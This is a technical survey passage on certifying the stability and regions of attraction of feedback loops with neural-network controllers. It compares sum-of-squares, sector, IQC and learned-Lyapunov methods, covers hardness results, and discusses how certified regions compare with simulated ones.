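No polynomial equation describes tanh exactly. One option is to keep inequalities such as sectors and slope bounds. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, by Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, proposes a different activation function:

τ(v) = cv / √(1 + c²v²), with c = 1.171

The substitute for tanh has the same S-shape and limits as tanh and stays within 0.045 of it. The conditions vy ≥ 0 and y²(1 + c²v²) = c²v² describe the substitute exactly. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* also gives a substitute for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Its conditions are y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0.48. ReLU has the same conditions with 0 in place of 0.48.

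The description is exact for a network trained with τ. A certificate for τ proves nothing about a network already trained with tanh, because the slope of τ at zero is 17% larger. For such a network, the paper suggests letting the output differ from τ(v) by a small bounded error, which avoids passing intervals from layer to layer. This description alone cannot prove convergence, because it allows a neuron with zero input to output a constant 0.04, so the modelled loop may settle away from the equilibrium. Adding a sector inequality would remove this possibility.

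### Nonlinear plants without a sector for the plant

Sums of squares also handle polynomial plants directly, in continuous time. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, apply them to the Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

ż₁ = z₂ and ż₂ = −z₁ − z₂ − z₁³ + u

The controller has two layers of two ReLU neurons. A V of degree 4 proves global stability. When a sector replaces the cubic term, the largest region certified is a circle of radius 0.2. The oscillator is globally stable without a controller, so another example uses a three-state plant that is not. There, a quadratic V certifies a network with five layers of five tanh neurons, and the certified region is close to the true one found by exhaustive search.

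Their third plant is the pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.5 Nms/rad, again with five layers of five tanh neurons. The sine is not a polynomial, so it still needs a sector bound. For angles up to 0.3 rad and speeds up to 1.4 rad/s, they find a V of degree 4. In their plot, its certified region is larger than those from the Zames–Falb multipliers of Pauli and colleagues, even though those regions were for the linearized pendulum. The methods of Yin and colleagues and of Korda found no solution for this network. Newton and Papachristodoulou give neither areas nor computing times. Their printed conditions require only that V does not increase, so proving convergence needs a small extra term that forces V to decrease.

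This method has a clear advantage over Zhang and Xu's in handling uncertain parameters. The rod length can vary between 0.2 and 0.8 m, and its inverse δ is a variable of the polynomials. Gravity's effect is then proportional to δ and the motor's to δ², so the two remain linked. Zhang and Xu lost this link by giving the matrix entries separate ranges, and they tested only lengths from 0.49 to 0.51 m. The polynomial program has a solution on the box of angles up to 0.1 rad and speeds up to 0.3 rad/s. This solution certifies only a level set of V inside the box, although the paper suggests that it certifies the whole box. The paper does not give the level set's size.

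### When a decreasing function proves stability

For the unstable loop x(k+1) = 2x(k) from the first section, the local program has the solution V = (x² − 4)²/5. V is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 3.2, and drops to 2.8 at x = 0.5. It falls because the state is moving away from the equilibrium.

*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* proves that this cannot happen in a closed set that contains the equilibrium and no trajectory leaves. Suppose that V is continuous and nonnegative in such a set and falls by at least |x|² at each step. Then V(x) is at least |x|², so V is larger than V(0) far from the equilibrium. In the remaining bounded part of the set, V has a minimum. If that minimum were at a state other than the equilibrium, V would be even lower at the next state, which is a contradiction. The equilibrium is therefore the only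 minimum, and V − V(0) is a Lyapunov function. No trajectory can leave the whole state space, so a global proof needs no further check.

For a local proof, the paper offers two remedies. One restricts V to functions that are zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Earlier local methods mostly used xᵀPx as V. The paper adds terms from the description of the network that are zero at the equilibrium and never negative. For example, a neuron with output max(x₁ − 1, 0) outputs zero at the equilibrium, so V may include any positive multiple of its output. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) extends this class, for instance with the gap between the softplus substitute and its tangent. After finding V, the analyst still has to find a level set of V that fits in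 the region.

The other remedy makes the region itself an unknown, σ(x) ≤ α, where σ is a sum of squares that is zero at the equilibrium. The program must show that V falls in this region and that no trajectory leaves it. The region need not be a level set of V, and V may be any nonnegative polynomial in the states and neuron outputs. But σ and α now appear in products with unknown multipliers, so the problem is not convex. The algorithm therefore alternates:

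1. Keep the shape σ fixed and increase α as far as possible.
2. Keep the multipliers from step 1 fixed, and look for a new σ and a larger α whose region contains the previous one.

The procedure starts from a small ellipsoid computed from a linear approximation of the loop. The certified region cannot shrink from one round to the next, but the final result may depend on the starting ellipsoid.

### A global and a local example

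The global example is a mass on a spring with a damper. Its controller has two neurons that use the softplus substitute, and its damping force follows the tanh substitute. The discrete-time model has the next state on both sides of its equation, so the paper treats it as a recurrent equilibrium network. A degree-4 V proves global stability. The mass would also come to rest without a controller, so the example mainly shows that the method handles such implicit equations.

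The printed V contains a small numerical error. Its matrix has a zero in the upper left corner and nonzero entries of up to 5 × 10⁻⁶ next to it, so it must have a negative eigenvalue. V therefore dips below zero, by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The error hardly matters here, but a rigorous proof requires rounding the solver's output to numbers that satisfy the equations exactly.

The local example has two states and an input limited to [−1, 1]:

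x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + 0.1x₂(k)

x₂(k+1) = 1.05x₂(k) + 0.1u(k)

No controller can bring the loop back once |x₂| reaches 2, because cancelling the growth of 0.05 × 2 takes the whole input. The network has two layers of five ReLU neurons and was trained on 62,500 samples to imitate a model predictive controller. Two more ReLUs clip its output. The proof uses a sparse selection of polynomials of degree 6, and σ has degree 4.

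The algorithm stopped after seven rounds with α = 2.84. The paper gives the region as a matrix of coefficients. Calculated from these coefficients, the region's area is about 3.0, and it extends to about 0.96 in x₁ and 1.07 in x₂. The region is smaller than the set of states from which the predictive controller's optimization problem has a solution, but it also contains some states outside that set. Detailleur and colleagues repeat both examples with the same results. Neither paper reports computing times. Neither applies an earlier certification method to these loops, so the examples do not show how much larger the region is than a quadratic certificate's.

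### What the hardness results imply

The 2025 papers cite a result that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single neuron. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, prove this for loops of the form

x(k+1) = (A₀ + φ(cᵀx(k))A₁)x(k)

where φ is a fixed function such as tanh or a step. The neuron's output multiplies the state, so the plant is not linear. The proof also uses the finite limits of φ and does not carry over to ReLU.

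The neuron switches between two matrices, and part of the state stores the order of switching. For any logical formula whose clauses have three literals each, Blondel and Tsitsiklis construct a loop that is unstable exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast test for stability would therefore also be a fast test for satisfiability. A formula with 20 variables and 90 clauses gives a loop with 1,933 states and one neuron.

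*On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) explains that NP-hardness of a similar problem means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always give the right answer in time polynomial in the length of the input. A semidefinite program of fixed degree takes polynomial time, so under the same assumption there must be stable loops that it fails to certify, whatever the degree. Any certificate it does find is still a proof. The hardness result also doesn't imply that any particular loop is hard, and its difficult cases have very many states, unlike a pendulum. Restricting the question to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium doesn't remove the hardness, since Blondel and Tsitsiklis note that their proof extends to local stability.

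For linear plants with ReLU networks, Korda proves an even stronger result: no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability in every case, however long it runs. The proof starts from a theorem by Blondel, Bournez and colleagues about linear systems whose states are clipped to [−1, 1], and writes the clipping as

sat(v) = ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) − 1

Therefore, no formula can give the required degree in advance. If one existed, an engineer could solve the program at that degree and treat failure as proof of instability. Blondel and colleagues also prove undecidability for continuous, piecewise affine systems with three states. A ReLU network can represent any such system, so undecidability already holds for loops with three states if the network may be arbitrarily large.

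Global asymptotic stability can also be undecidable when the network is replaced with the controller it imitates. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) proves this for linear plants under model predictive control, though it notes that the question may become decidable for narrower classes of loops.

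## How certified regions compare with simulated ones

No formula gives the polynomial degree a loop needs, so an engineer who gets a small certified region cannot tell from the program whether the loop or the method caused it. If simulated trajectories also converge from many states outside the certified region, the certificate is probably conservative. But simulated regions have errors too, which can make a certificate look better or worse than it is.

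### How to make a simulated region

The engineer chooses a grid of starting states, simulates the loop from each one for a fixed number of steps (the horizon), and tests the final state for convergence. The simulated region consists of the starting states whose final states pass.

The result depends on both the horizon and the test. For the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7 tanh(x(k)), the true limit is 3.49. The table gives the largest starting state that passes each of two tests.

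| Steps | Final state within 0.01 of zero | Final state within 10 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.83 | 4.55 |
| 20 | 3.21 | 3.67 |
| 30 | 3.45 | 3.52 |

The strict test rejects states that converge slowly, and the loose test accepts states that diverge slowly. States on which the two tests disagree are still undecided. Near the boundary between converging and diverging states, a trajectory's distance from that boundary grows by only 20% per step, so halving the width of the undecided band takes about four more simulation steps.

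The grid adds an error of up to one spacing at the boundary, and it can miss narrow gaps inside the region. In continuous time, the simulation's time step can also introduce errors. For ẋ = −50x, forward Euler integration with a step of 0.05 seconds multiplies the state by −1.5 each time, so a loop that settles almost at once appears to diverge. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) warn of this effect in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* because they use simulated trajectories to decide how far to extend their training region.

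Systems with more than a few states require random samples instead of a grid. If a region fills a share p of a box, N samples estimate its volume with a relative error of about 1/√(Np). The region Li and colleagues find for a cart-pole system fills about 0.6% of its box, so 50 million samples give a relative error of about 0.2%.

### Volumes, slices and rays

The ratio of the two regions' volumes sums up the comparison in one number, but how it relates to their widths depends on the dimension. If the certified region is 0.8 times as wide as the simulated one along every axis, it has 0.64 times the area in two dimensions and 0.26 times the volume in six. A region with 150,000 times the volume of another in six dimensions is on average only 7.3 times as wide.

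An engineer can compare the certified and simulated regions on a slice, a plane in which all but two coordinates are fixed, usually at their equilibrium values. A slice is easy to draw but does not show states in which several of the fixed coordinates deviate at once. The engineer can also follow a ray from the equilibrium and record where each region ends. If the ray leaves the simulated region only once, bisection can locate that end to within a thousandth of the search range in ten simulations.

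Rays also show where the certified region is smaller than the simulated one. The table gives results along rays for the linearized pendulum with the one-neuron controller u = −0.7 tanh(2θ + 0.3ω) and the function V = 10θ² + 4θω + ω², for two half-widths of the neuron's input interval.

| Direction | Certified, half-width 1 | Certified, half-width 1.79 | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle when released from rest (rad) | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
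| Speed when passing upright (rad/s) | 1.55 | 2.77 | 4.5 |

The true limits lie on the trajectory that ends at the unstable equilibrium at 0.90 rad. This trajectory is almost a straight line in the plane of angle and speed, and it crosses the upright position at 4.5 rad/s.

### The published pendulum portrait

Yin and colleagues draw the certified ellipse of their trained pendulum controller over a phase portrait, a plot of simulated trajectories in the plane of angle and speed. Green curves lie inside the region of attraction and red ones outside it. A converging curve provides more information than a single starting state, because every point on the curve is also a starting state that converges. But the paper doesn't report how long the simulations ran, how convergence was tested, or the area of either region, so it doesn't provide enough information to calculate a ratio of the certified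 area to the simulated one.

The assumptions behind the ellipse may still account for part of the gap. The paper has circulated with two sets of assumptions. One allows angles up to 2.5 rad and a first-layer half-width of 0.5, as in the pendulum section. The other allows angles up to 0.73 rad (42 degrees) and a half-width of 0.1. With the second set, the ellipse cannot contain any angle above 42 degrees, even if the loop behaves well there. The 0.7 Nm motor can hold the rod still up to 72 degrees from upright, so this set may exclude many starting states from which the pendulum would recover.

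### Where the gap comes from

#### The shape of the ellipse

In the table of rays, the ellipse for the half-width 1.79 reaches 97% of the true limit at rest, so an ellipse of the same shape could be almost no larger. But in the direction of speed it reaches only about 60%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the ellipse's shape, and very little from the neuron's sector. Another quadratic V could reach further in speed, but no ellipse can fill a region whose boundary is nearly straight.

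#### The interval on which the sectors hold

With the same V, the area certified with a half-width of 1 is less than a third of the area certified with 1.79. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest trying several half-widths and keeping the one that gives the largest region. The local version of the sum-of-squares method in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* has a similar limit, because it describes the network only on a set that the analyst fixes beforehand.

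#### Lost links between neurons

The two-neuron controller in the first section had the same true region as its one-neuron version, but sector constraints alone could certify at most a third of it. Links across time also matter. In the car example, adding the off-by-one constraint enlarged the certified ellipsoid.

Methods that pass bounds through the network also lose track of how quantities depend on each other. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, x − 0.5x is between −0.5 and 0.5, but plain interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and returns the range from −1.5 to 1.5. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial from May 2026, explains that the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier avoids much of this loss by working backwards from the output. It keeps each bound as a linear function of earlier quantities, so it can still combine the two terms in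 x.

#### The plant's own nonlinearity

The pendulum certificate bounds the sine by a sector, so it must hold for a range of gravity torques at each angle, although the real pendulum has only one. This can shrink the certified region. The clearest example is the Duffing oscillator in the previous section, where using a sector for the cubic term reduced a global certificate to a small circle.

#### Perturbations that the simulation never tried

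Some of the apparent gap arises because the simulation leaves out uncertainty that the certificate covers, not because the certificate is conservative. For the one-neuron loop with an uncertain actuator, the certified limit of 3.14 was exact, but a simulation with a perfect actuator gives 3.49, which makes the certified limit look 10% too low. The car's ellipsoid also holds for every actuator in its uncertainty set. A fair comparison would simulate the worst of these actuators, which are hard to find by trial.

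Disturbances have the same effect. The tutorial gives a test in which a disturbance w may raise V at each step by a known amount:

V(x(k+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(k)) + ψ(w(k))

If ψ(w) never exceeds ν, a trajectory that starts in a set V ≤ ρ with ρ ≥ ν/κ stays there. For the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k) with |w| ≤ 0.1, choosing V = x², ψ(w) = 2w² and κ = 0.5 gives |x| ≤ 0.2 as the smallest such set. This bound is exact, since a constant disturbance of 0.1 drives the state toward 0.2. A simulation that draws w at random from the allowed range produces a typical |x| of about 0.07 and would almost never come close to 0.2.

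### Level sets against sectors in a positive system

*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* compares several regions for the same network and plant. As the section on the car mentioned, its test applies to continuous-time loops with certain sign patterns, called positive systems. The example has two states and is unstable without control:

ẋ₁ = −7x₁ + 5x₂ + u

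ẋ₂ = 6x₁ + x₂ + 2u

The network takes y = x₁ + x₂ as input and imitates a conventional controller. For y up to 12.2, its output lies between −3y and −1.276y. The control law −1.276y is almost the weakest linear control that still stabilizes the plant.

The sector method uses a linear function in place of a quadratic one. While both states are nonnegative and y is at most 12.2, the sum x₁ + 2.4x₂ cannot increase. The paper derives from this that every nonnegative starting state with y ≤ 5.12 converges. The second method solves one LMI for a quadratic V and then looks for the largest level at which V falls everywhere on the boundary. It finds V ≤ 32, where

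V = 0.1235x₁² + 0.2646x₁x₂ + 0.3919x₂²

The printed numbers allow a closer comparison than the paper makes. The table gives areas within the quadrant of nonnegative states.

| Region | Area | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5.12 | 13 | Proof in the paper |
| x₁ + 2.4x₂ ≤ 12.2 | 31 | Same proof, without its last simplification |
| V ≤ 18.3 | 48 | Sector, for y up to 12.2 |
| V ≤ 32 | 84 | Sampled boundary points |

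The second region is valid because y never exceeds x₁ + 2.4x₂, so the last step of the paper's derivation loses more than half the area for no benefit. The third region is the largest level set of V on which y stays within 12.2, so the sector bound can be used to prove that V falls there. The fourth reaches y = 16.1, where the sector bound no longer applies, so the algorithm computes the actual rate of change of V at sample points on the boundary. This can reveal a larger region, but it is not a proof, since V might rise between samples. The increase from 48 to 84 therefore comes partly from a less conservative method and partly from accepting weaker evidence.

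The paper also applies the IQC method of Yin and colleagues, which gives the smallest region of the three. Part of the difference in size comes from the sign pattern, which the IQC method does not use. The IQC ellipse also includes states of mixed sign, to which the sector method's result does not apply. The sector method took 0.0005 seconds, the IQC method 1.03 seconds and the level-set search 5.45 seconds.

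### Learned Lyapunov functions

A neural network can represent a Lyapunov function whose level sets are far from elliptical. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train one together with the controller, either in quadratic form or as

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

where φ is a network, R a trainable matrix, ε a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The second term is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, so only the decrease of V needs checking.

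After training, α,β-CROWN does this check over a box, which it splits wherever its bounds are inconclusive. According to the tutorial, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the smaller boxes at once. A good rule is to split a box along the side where the linear bound changes most. If time runs out before the check finishes, the result is inconclusive.

#### The same model with two certificates

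Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box and then certified the largest level set that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues require less. At each state in the box, one of two things must hold:

- V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction and the next state is still in the box.
- V is at least ρ.

The certified region is the part of the box where V < ρ. The level set is allowed to extend beyond the box because the first condition keeps trajectories from leaving through the box's sides.

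One example is the loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) with two states, the Lyapunov function V = |x|², and the box from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. The older procedure certifies the unit disk, which has an area of 3.14, and the new one certifies the whole square, which has an area of 4. With six states, the new region would have about 12 times the volume of the old one.

Yang and colleagues also apply both procedures to controllers and Lyapunov functions trained with an earlier method, for a pendulum and for a vehicle that follows a path. The new condition certifies a larger region in both cases. Only the certificate changes, so the comparison is direct, but the paper shows it as a plot and gives no areas. The new verification was also faster on larger systems, taking 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart with a pole and 217 instead of 1,935 for a six-state aircraft model. The older code for the aircraft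 had overlooked part of the box, so Yang and colleagues timed both programs on the part it covered.

They then train controllers of their own, including one that controls a pendulum using only measurements of its angle. The pendulum's motor is so weak that it can hold the rod still only up to 19 degrees from upright. A plot shows the certified region over simulated trajectories in two slices of the four-dimensional space of states and estimation errors. They again report no volumes.

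#### Aiming for the true boundary

Li and colleagues train V to approximate a function whose level sets expand to the exact region of attraction. Zubov's theorem describes such a function W, which is zero at the equilibrium and approaches 1 at the boundary of the region. One choice is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫|x(t)|ᵖ dt)

with the integral taken along the whole trajectory from x, and with positive constants a and p. A trajectory that takes long to settle has a large integral and a W close to 1.

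For ẋ = −x + x³, the region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1. With a = 1 and p = 2, the integral is −½ ln(1 − x²), which gives

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²)

This equals 1 exactly at the two ends. The level set W ≤ 0.99 already covers 99.7% of the interval.

During training, the program picks states inside the current estimate and states where V is close to 1. It also simulates trajectories and enlarges the training box to include every state on the ones that converge. In a second stage, it searches for states that violate the decrease condition and trains on them.

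The verification covers the states where c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. It proves that every trajectory starting in V ≤ c₂ enters the small set V ≤ c₁ and stays there, but not that it reaches the equilibrium. For the cart with a pole, this inner set has only 0.003% of the region's volume but about 7% of its width, because the system has four state variables. The tutorial's introductory example of a Lyapunov check leaves a similar gap because it allows an error of 10⁻⁶ in the decrease condition. With a decay rate of 0.1 per step, the check proves only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵.

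#### Volumes and verification times

Li and colleagues compare their average region volumes with those of three earlier methods. The table shows some of the systems and two of these methods, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024). The third method, by Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023), was used to train the models that Yang and colleagues later recertified. Its average region for the cart had a volume of only 0.021. The last column shows how Li and colleagues checked their own regions. "Search" means that a gradient search found no violation of the conditions, and "simulation" means that sampled trajectories converged.

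| System | States | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 18 | 130 | 303 | Proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 71 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 217 | 306 | 1,169 | Proof |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | – | 0.93 | 306 | Proof |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 2.3 | 45 | 6.6 million | Search |
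| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | – | – | 1.2 billion | Simulation |

According to the paper's abstract, the volumes are at least five times those of the earlier methods, but the factor for the double integrator is 2.3. The 0.93 for the cart comes from the only successful training run out of five.

These volumes depend on the controller as well as the quality of the certificate, because each method trains a different controller. On the pendulum, for example, the average region from Yang and colleagues' method is a third as large with the strong motor as with the weak one. The best possible region cannot shrink when the motor gets stronger, because any controller that respects the weak motor's limit also respects the strong motor's. The smaller average must therefore come from training.

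The volume also depends on whether angles a full turn apart count as different states. Li and colleagues' box for the strong motor extends 30 rad in each direction, nearly five full turns. The part of that box within half a turn of upright has an area of about 1,500, so about half or more of their average region must lie further out. The region may already contain the same rod positions with a different number of turns.

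The verification times show how quickly the difficulty grows. Yang and colleagues use discrete-time models, while Li and colleagues use continuous-time models, which also require bounds on the gradient of V.

| System | States | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 4 s |
| Path following | 2 | 39 s | 4 s |
| Pendulum, angle measured only | 4 | 94 s | – |
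| Cart with a pole | 4 | – | 21 h |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 h | 58 h |
| Quadrotor with distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 h | – |

For the two-state systems, dReal, an older solver that proves statements about real numbers, took between 30 and 10,000 times as long as Li and colleagues' verifier. Their 58-hour verification of the quadrotor proves only that trajectories cannot leave the set V ≤ 0.2. This set is much smaller than the region whose volume is given in the previous table, which extends to a level of about 0.89.

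#### What the weaker checks leave open

For the three-dimensional quadrotor, Li and colleagues simulated more than a million trajectories from the region, and all of them converged. If the samples were spread evenly, we can be 95% confident that trajectories fail to converge from less than about three millionths of the region's volume. The simulations cannot rule out failures entirely, and longer gradient searches found states where V does not decrease.

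Estimating volume by counting samples also has limits in six dimensions. For the planar quadrotor, none of 50 million samples fell in the inner set V ≤ c₁, and the paper lists its volume as zero. But the sampling box is so large that finding no samples in the set rules out only volumes above about 250, which is more than five times the volume of the whole region that the method of Shi and colleagues certified.

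In one experiment, Li and colleagues stopped training after the first stage for the cart and the planar quadrotor. In every run, all sampled trajectories converged, but the gradient search also found violations of the decrease condition. A violation does not mean the loop diverges, since V may rise briefly on a trajectory that later converges. The controllers may already have been good enough, but there was no certificate until the second stage corrected V and the controller together.
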